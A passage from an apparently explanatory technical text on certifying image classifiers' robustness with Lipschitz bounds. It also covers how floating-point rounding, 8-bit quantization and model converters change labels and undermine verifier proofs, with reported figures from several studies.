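A condition number describes only very small changes, so it cannot be used to prove that a label holds for a given ε. Such a proof can use a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that the margins of any two images differ by at most L times the distance between the images. A change of size ε then lowers the margin by at most Lε, so the label cannot change if the margin exceeds Lε. The certified distance is therefore the margin divided by L. For a linear score, L = ‖w‖ and this equals the distance to the decision boundary. For a network it is usually smaller, because the margin rarely falls at the maximum rate L all the way to the boundary.

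Many methods bound the change in the whole list of scores instead of the margin. Such a bound allows the winning score to fall while its rival rises, so the margin must exceed √2 × Lε for Euclidean distances, or 2Lε if L relates the largest change in any score to the largest change in any pixel. Brau and colleagues note that once L is known, each certificate takes only one run of the network.

A small enough L is hard to find. Virmaux and Scaman showed in 2018 that computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard (recounted in *LiST*, 2026), so researchers use upper bounds. The *spectral norm* of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs, and ReLU never enlarges a difference. The product of all the layers' spectral norms is therefore a valid L for the whole network.

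This product can be far too large, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles its first value and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together the two layers leave positive values unchanged. Ten such pairs give a bound of 2²⁰, more than a million, for a network whose true constant is 1.

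A single constant must also be large enough for the image where the classifier's output changes fastest, which may be far from the photograph being checked. The interval and linear bounds in the previous section avoid this problem because they cover only the pixel ranges around that photograph.

Better calculations give tighter bounds. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports reducing a certified bound for CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58. If these figures bound how much the scores can change per unit of Euclidean distance between inputs, a score margin of 5 certifies a distance of 0.26 instead of 0.10.

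### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Most current work designs the network so that the product of norms is close to the true constant. The usual method gives every layer a norm of 1 by making its weight matrix *orthogonal*, meaning it preserves all lengths. A training penalty can bring the weights close to this form. To guarantee a strict bound, some methods compute the weights from a formula that always yields matrices of norm at most 1, and others keep each matrix orthogonal at every training step.

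Lowering L does not help if the margins shrink in proportion. Dividing all scores by 1,000, for example, makes both L and the margins a thousand times smaller and leaves every certificate unchanged. Training must therefore enlarge the margins while L stays fixed, for example by penalising any margin below √2 × Lε. The abstaining classifier of Leino and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same threshold. It sets the score for "abstain" to the runner-up's score plus √2 × Lε, so the network outputs a label only when that label is certified out to distance ε.

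Brau and colleagues use a CIFAR-10 photograph to compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change to the image of size about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. The other network had a certified distance of about 0.24, which implies a margin of only 0.34. Its margin was thirty times smaller, yet its label was guaranteed over more than three times the distance. The certificate also covers changes of up to ε = 0.24 / √3072 = 0.0043 in every pixel value, or about one grey level.

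Such networks were long hard to scale up, and most had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters. These networks combine information from different parts of the image by shifting values to neighbouring positions instead of using convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. On ImageNet, the networks' certified accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 1 was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

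An ℓ2 limit of 1 is still small for a large photograph. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it guarantees coverage only if each value changes by at most 1/388, about two-thirds of a grey level. The certificate does not rule out a flip when every value moves by one full level.

More training data also helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Transformers are harder to certify because their attention layers multiply together quantities computed from the image, so their slope has no limit that holds for all inputs. Pixel values have a limited range, so a finite bound is possible, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

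### Stable networks that training does not find

These special designs are needed because ordinary training does not always find a robust network when one exists. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* that for some tasks training cannot find such a network if the sizes of its layers are fixed in advance. They call the resulting networks "unstable", meaning sensitive to small input changes, so this theorem is also about conditioning.

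In these tasks, each input has at least two coordinates between 0 and 1, and the true label depends only on the first. The label alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes that narrow towards zero, with borders at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in one version. The data points lie inside the stripes, away from the borders. But each point's second coordinate also reveals its label, because it is 0 for one label and a tiny number δ for the other.

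A small network can label every point correctly by dividing the second coordinate by δ, but a change of size δ then flips the label. To be robust, a network must follow the stripes along the first coordinate, so its output has to rise and fall repeatedly. The output of a ReLU network of fixed size can change direction only a limited number of times, so with enough stripes the network cannot follow them all. The second coordinate is a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and a network of this size cannot be accurate without it.

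The theorem fixes the layer sizes of a ReLU network and draws a large enough number of training and test points. With high probability, three things are then true:

- Some network of that size labels every training and test point correctly.
- For every network of that size, however trained, one tiny change to at most two coordinates produces an output wrong by at least 1/2 at q or more of the points. (The construction chooses δ last, so this change can be as small as one likes.)
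- A network of another size labels every point correctly and stays correct within a small distance of each.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the network has to grow with the data, because no training method with fixed layer sizes, including adversarial training, solves the problem, and more data can make it worse.

The conclusion is correct for these tasks, but there are reasons to doubt that it explains mistakes on photographs. The tasks are artificial, and in the version above the sixteenth stripe is already narrower than one grey level. The theorem also requires an enormous amount of data. If we add one to each hidden layer's size and multiply the results, the number of data points must exceed a constant times that product raised to the power 3/2. For two hidden layers of 100 units, this is about a million times the constant, and for ten such layers it is about 10³⁰ times the constant.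 Real networks are usually deep, and no image collection is close to that large.

Even with enough data, the theorem may guarantee very few vulnerable points. The guaranteed number q grows only as the 2/3 power of the number of points, so it becomes a smaller fraction of larger datasets. Attacks on ordinary image classifiers, by contrast, succeed on nearly every photograph. The robust network is not very robust either, since doubling the data divides its guaranteed distance by 16.

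A second theorem in the same paper covers training programs that can read their data to any accuracy they request, but never exactly. For any such program, even a randomized one, there are training sets for which a network that fits the data exists, but the program cannot compute it with probability above 1/2. The proof uses the same striped tasks, where fitting the data with a small network depends on the second coordinate. No finite number of digits is enough to tell whether that coordinate is exactly zero or just very small.

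## Label changes caused by rounding and reduced precision

A classifier can also change its label for an image that nobody has altered. Computers round numbers during calculations, so a classifier's scores shift slightly when the machine, the software or the number format changes. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the shifts are so small that they almost never flip the label of a real photograph. Converting a network to 8-bit arithmetic can change a few labels in every hundred while accuracy stays the same. Rounding also affects proofs of consistency, because most verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, which deployed networks don't use.

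### Rounding and the order of addition

Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number, so it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. Working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision. Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives the correct answer, 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this example to show the effect of precision. The order of operations also matters, because single precision gives 1 if the subtraction comes first.

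The order in which a computer adds the same numbers can depend on the processor, the software library and how many images the program handles at once. Some programs for graphics processors add each partial result as soon as it is ready, so the order can differ between two runs on the same machine. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of text classifiers, gives the effect of addition order on the result as the root numerical cause when one fixed model returns different labels for the same text.

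For a sum of moderate numbers the effect is small. Each single-precision operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard bound that holds for every order of addition. Apart from a negligible term for extremely small numbers, the error in w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

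In the earlier linear example, each of the 784 weights was 0.05 or −0.05 and no pixel exceeded 1, so the second factor is at most 39.2. The first factor is about 0.000047. Rounding can therefore change the margin by at most about 0.0018, which is less than 1/400 of the 0.8 margin.

This error is also equivalent to a small change to the image. Each term wᵢxᵢ has a relative error of at most 0.0047%, which affects the sum in the same way as changing pixel xᵢ by that percentage. The computed margin is therefore the exact margin of an image whose pixels differ from the original's by at most about a hundredth of a grey level, while flipping this label takes a change of about five grey levels.

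Half precision, a 16-bit format, keeps 11 significant bits, which raises the same bound to about 18. That is far more than the margin, but the label may not flip, because the bound assumes that every rounding error pushes the sum the same way. Actual errors mostly cancel, as the effects of random pixel changes do.

### A sensitive function computed stably, and the reverse

The linear classifier is sensitive to small input changes, yet a computer can calculate its margin accurately. A classifier can also be insensitive to small input changes while a computer may calculate its margin inaccurately. Suppose a classifier labels a grey photograph of 224 by 224 pixels "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. If every pixel is 0.6, the classifier is not sensitive, because the label holds until the whole picture darkens by 0.1, or about 25 grey levels.

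Suppose a program adds the 50,176 pixel values one at a time in half precision. Once the running total reaches 2,048, the next number the format can hold is 2,050. Adding 0.6 rounds back to 2,048, so the total stops growing. The program divides 2,048 by 50,176, gets 0.04 and returns "dark". If it instead adds the values in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it gets an average of 0.60 in the same format.

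Adding the numbers in a better order solves the problem for the brightness classifier but not for the linear classifier, whose true margin falls below zero when the pixels move by five grey levels. A developer who wants that label to hold has to change the weights.

Networks with many layers are harder to analyse because each layer passes its rounding errors to the next. But if no score changes by more than η, the label stays the same whenever the margin between the top two scores exceeds 2η, because in the worst case the top score falls by η and its rival rises by η. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiseleva, 2026) states this rule for reduced precision, but it applies to any network and any source of error.

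### Flips from summation order alone

The order of addition alone can flip a label if the input is close enough to the decision boundary. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) first tested a linear classifier on inputs of 1,000 values. They placed inputs exactly on the boundary, where the margin should be zero, and varied the order of addition. The computed margin varied by about ±3 × 10⁻⁹. Over 1,000 ordinary runs on a graphics processor, it varied by about ±0.9 × 10⁻⁹.

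Moving the inputs away from the boundary eventually stopped the flips. Ordinary runs stopped producing them at a distance of 0.7 × 10⁻⁹, and none of the orders tried flipped a label beyond 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. These distances are surprisingly large for the double precision the paper reports. If the input values were typically about 1, the standard bound would limit the error to roughly 10⁻¹³. The test may have used much larger inputs, or part of the calculation may have run in lower precision.

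They also tested graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. These networks add up information from each item's neighbours in no fixed order, which makes them a good place to look for the effect. The researchers trained 100 copies of a ten-layer network on one citation dataset and ran each copy 10,000 times on each of 500 papers. On average, a copy labelled 405 papers correctly in every run, the same number as when the order of addition was fixed.

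According to the paper's abstract, standard tests may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%. That figure comes from deliberately manipulating the order of addition, not from ordinary reruns. None of these experiments used images, and they don't show how many photographs lie close enough to a decision boundary for the order of addition to change their labels.

### Converting image classifiers to other formats

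Developers often train a network in one program and then convert it for another, such as the software on a phone. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, a November 2026 preprint, Rane measured how many labels this changes. Rane converted four ImageNet classifiers and one text classifier with four widely used converters (ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, ExecuTorch and LiteRT), then compared the converted networks' labels for 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences with the original networks' labels.

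None of the 34 conversions that stayed strictly in 32-bit arithmetic (27 image classifiers and 7 text classifiers) changed any labels. With no flips in 7,854 images, the true flip rate for any one image conversion is below 0.04% with 95% confidence. Changing the number of images processed together, the number of processor threads or the software version also made no difference.

The largest change in any score among these conversions was 0.0045. By the 2η rule, a label could have flipped only if the image's margin was 0.009 or less, meaning a confidence ratio of at most about 1.009 between the top two classes. Images this close to a tie must exist, but they are evidently rare among photographs.

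TensorRT's default setting changed the labels of 1 to 9 images per network. This setting rounds the numbers it multiplies to about half-precision accuracy, even in a nominally 32-bit conversion. TensorRT's explicit half-precision setting changed 10 to 26 labels per network, or at most 0.33%.

An 8-bit conversion rounds much more coarsely than single precision, replacing each weight and intermediate value with the nearest of at most 256 evenly spaced levels. If the values range from 0 to 6, the levels are about 0.024 apart, so rounding can shift a value by up to about 0.012, compared with less than a millionth in single precision. The converter usually chooses the range from a small sample of images, called calibration images.

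The table gives the share of labels that each converter's standard 8-bit method changed, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points. Two combinations failed to build or load.

| Network | ONNX Runtime | TensorRT | ExecuTorch | LiteRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.07% (−0.15) | 8.11% (−1.86) | 2.48% (−0.48) | 2.42% (−0.42) |
| DeiT tiny | 9.73% (−0.80) | failed | failed | 3.65% (−0.06) |
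| MobileNetV3 Large | 26.48% (−13.81) | 73.07% (−55.35) | 10.19% (−2.57) | 10.68% (−2.76) |
| EfficientNet B0 | 72.93% (−59.69) | 98.13% (−84.25) | 16.97% (−9.33) | 17.44% (−9.60) |

Rane counted a conversion as preserving accuracy if the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy lay within one percentage point of zero. Four of the 14 conversions met this standard, three of ResNet-50 and one of DeiT, and each changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of labels. These changes barely affect accuracy because corrections and new errors nearly cancel out. The ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50 corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. It changed about 320 labels, so roughly 100 more must have gone from one wrong class to another.

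For most of the affected images, the top two labels had similar confidence scores. In one typical case, the original ResNet-50 gave "golden retriever" a confidence of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12. LiteRT's 8-bit version gave "cocker spaniel" 0.16 and "golden retriever" 0.12.

### A prediction that failed

Before the main experiments, Rane registered two predictions about which images' labels would flip. The first was that, for every 8-bit conversion, a randomly chosen flipped image would have a smaller margin (the difference between the top two confidences) than a randomly chosen unflipped one at least 85% of the time. The second was that any two conversions of the same network would flip the same images at least three times as often as expected by chance.

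Both predictions failed on MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, the networks that lost accuracy under every converter. The margin test scored as low as 68% and 63% on them. A conversion that changes most labels must change many confident ones, and its flips can overlap with another conversion's only slightly more often than chance. For example, when one conversion flips 98% of images, no other can share its flips more than 1.02 times as often as chance.

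Both predictions held on ResNet-50 and DeiT. The margin test scored 90% to 97% on ResNet-50 and 92% to 96% on DeiT, and 84% of the labels that LiteRT flipped on DeiT were for the 10% of images with the smallest margins. Rane concludes that the margin predicts flips when a conversion works well but not when it is broken. This is plausible given the 2η rule, but Rane made this narrower claim after seeing the results on two networks, so it needs a separate test.

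Changing the calibration images changed about as many labels as the conversion itself. Two ONNX Runtime versions of ResNet-50, calibrated on different sets of 256 images, disagreed on 3.44% of labels. The 4.07% flip rate therefore applies to one build, and another build made by the same method might have a noticeably different rate.

As a practical check, Rane suggests comparing labels on the 200 images with the smallest margins in a pool of 2,000 training images. This check detected all 40 image conversions that flipped at least 0.5% of the main test images. It works because labels flip more often in this set. For example, LiteRT's version of ResNet-50 changed 51 of these 200 labels, compared with 10 in a random set of 200.

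### The same 8-bit network on different chips

The same 8-bit network can label an image differently on different chips. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same ResNet-50 file on several kinds of processor, with the spacing between levels fixed in the file. In 32-bit arithmetic, every pair of processors gave the same labels for all 1,000 images. In 8-bit arithmetic, two processors that ran the same low-level code again matched on all 1,000, but pairs that ran different code matched on only 958 to 965. Accuracy was about the same on all the processors.

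Two programs running the same 8-bit network can produce different results because they round differently when scaling each total back down to 8 bits. If the scaled total is 12.5, for instance, one program may round it to 12 and the other to 13, so the next layer receives a slightly different input. The order of addition has no effect, because 8-bit networks add whole numbers and those sums are exact in any order.

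Shin concludes that sharing the low-level code is enough to guarantee identical labels. The evidence is thin because only one pair of processors in the study shared it, although exact sums followed by identical rounding should give identical results. The finding that different programs disagree is better supported, since four pairs had similar disagreement rates. Such disagreement matters for cars that run the same network on two processors and compare the answers, because the two could disagree on about 4% of images without either being faulty.

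### Choosing the number of bits by label changes

Kiseleva proposes testing for label changes before choosing a number format. The method, boundary-aware stopping, tries progressively fewer bits and keeps the smallest number that stays within several limits, including limits on lost accuracy, changed labels, and how far the decision boundary moves. Kiseleva estimates this movement by dividing the change in the gap between the top two scores by the length of that gap's gradient.

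Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many labels will change. Storing a CIFAR-10 network's weights in 6 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points but changed 5.3% of labels, including 24.5% of those for the images with the smallest margins. On a small collection of handwritten digits, the stopping rule reduced the share of changed labels from 0.94% to 0.22%. Extra limits can only rule out formats, so the rule improves consistency by keeping more bits, which makes the network larger.

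Kiseleva also tried to preserve the boundary at a fixed number of bits by rounding the weights to protect images with small margins. At 4 bits, this reduced the share of low-margin images whose top two classes changed order only from 36.0% to 35.6%, and accuracy dropped.

*Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (Kotla and Gomez, 2026) compares 32-bit and 8-bit networks that classify breast abnormalities as malignant or benign. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.0% at 32 bits to 66.5% at 8 bits. On the images where the two versions' confidences differed most, the 8-bit version was right only 30% of the time, compared with 71% on the rest. Because there are only two classes, exactly one version is right when the label changes, and on these images it was usually the 32-bit one. Kotla and Gomez suggest using such disagreement as a warning sign when no correct labels are available.

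### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Rounding can undermine a robustness proof in two ways. The verifier may round its own calculations, so that it computes a lower bound on the margin slightly above zero when the true value is below zero. The network may also round when it runs, so that its margin differs from the one the verifier analysed. Carefully designed verifiers account for their own rounding, but Murray lists many verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, that model the network as if it used exact arithmetic.

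Szász and colleagues therefore call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its proofs are correct for the ideal network, which computes with exact real numbers. They call it *practically sound* if its proofs are correct for the network as it runs, including every order of addition that may occur.

A verifier's interval bounds can be correct for the ideal network, which uses exact arithmetic, but wrong for the deployed network, which rounds. To account for its own rounding, a verifier rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up. Suppose it evaluates 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right in single precision. Every step is exact, so it reports 1, which is correct for the ideal network. A deployed network that adds the 1 before subtracting gets 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. If the verifier follows the network's order, its range is 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2 after the first step and 0 to 2 after the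 second, which contains both answers.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed result if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the network. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, the verifier would need an order that gives the smallest possible result. They suspect that finding one is NP-hard, and they do not offer a practically sound verifier.

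Their results show that false proofs are possible, but don't show that they are common in ordinary networks. They and Murray both show that deliberately chosen weights can widen the gap between the ideal network and the deployed one, which matters when a network comes from an untrusted source.

### How far certificates fail on trained networks

Murray measured the gap for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant L, which guarantee a label when the margin exceeds Lε. Such certificates usually understate a network's robustness, so they might have left enough room for rounding errors. Murray used an existing certifier that calculates in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so any false certificate would have to come from rounding in the network.

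Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, which classify MNIST digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. In each case the certifier guaranteed a label within some ℓ2 distance of an image, but the network gave a different label inside that distance when it ran in single precision. The distances were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ in half precision and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ or less in double precision.

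The single-precision distances are too small to matter for ordinary image files. Changing one pixel by one grey level moves an image by 0.0039, about 2,000 times the largest of these distances. The images also lay almost exactly on a decision boundary, because Murray searched for them there.

Murray then searched around every certified test image at the distances normally used for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3. This search considered only 8-bit images and found no false certificates. It could have missed some, but the result is unsurprising because most test images pass the certificate by a margin much larger than single-precision rounding errors.

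### A separate allowance for rounding

Rounding makes a score change in steps instead of smoothly, so two inputs can be as close together as the format allows and still have scores one step apart. No single Lipschitz constant limits the ratio of score change to input change for every format, so a larger constant cannot fix the remaining gap. Murray therefore keeps the constant L for the ideal network and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the margin.

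The certificate compares the image x, whose margin the network has computed, with an unknown image x′ within distance ε. The argument has three steps:

1. The ideal margin at x is at least the computed margin minus E₁, a bound on the rounding error at x.
2. The ideal margin at x′ is lower than at x by at most Lε.
3. The computed margin at x′ is at least the ideal margin there minus E₂, a bound on the rounding error anywhere within ε of x.

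The label therefore holds on the real machine if the computed margin exceeds Lε + E₁ + E₂. In the linear example, L is 1.4 and each rounding error is below 0.002, so the guaranteed distance falls from 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.571 to 0.796 / 1.4 = 0.569.

For a deeper network, Murray calculates the rounding bound one layer at a time. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The method also checks that no number grows too large for the format. A proof assistant has checked the theory, though not the program that applies it.

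Adding up worst-case errors over many layers gives a conservative bound. If developers can test the network before releasing it, they can tighten the bound by also running it in double precision to measure the actual rounding error at x and the actual size of the intermediate values. The table gives the share of test images certified under each approach. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters, here divided into 62 or 47 classes.

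| Dataset | ε | Rounding ignored | Worst-case allowance | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Allowing for worst-case rounding error removes few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where it removes more than half. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the image vector, while the allowance for input changes grows with ε. CIFAR-10 combines long image vectors with a small ε, so rounding takes up a much larger share of the margin. Network size does not explain the loss, because the network for 62 classes of characters has the same hidden layers and loses only about one point.

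The certificates are lost mostly because the worst-case bound is much larger than the actual rounding errors. Their loss does not mean that rounding changes those labels. Murray searched for such cases at the standard distances and found none, and neither Rane nor Shin saw a label change in strict 32-bit arithmetic.

Other ways of allowing for rounding can cause a larger drop in certified images. Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, a verifier based on linear bounds that can also account for the network's rounding. On CIFAR-10, allowing for rounding reduced the share of images both correctly classified and certified from 41.3% to 3.0% for GPUPoly, even with a lenient allowance, and from 36.0% to 27.5% for Murray's method with measurements. GPUPoly adds an allowance for every multiplication in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the layers. Neither method could certify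 anything in half precision.

Proofs for a 32-bit network also do not carry over to its 8-bit version unless the margin stays above 2η throughout the box and no score changes by more than η there. Measuring score changes on test images cannot establish that limit on score changes, because the worst change may occur at an image nobody tested. It is safer to verify the 8-bit network itself, using the rounding rules of the chip that will run it. Its whole-number sums are exact in any order, so the verifier would need to know how the chip rounds when it scales the totals, but not the order of addition.
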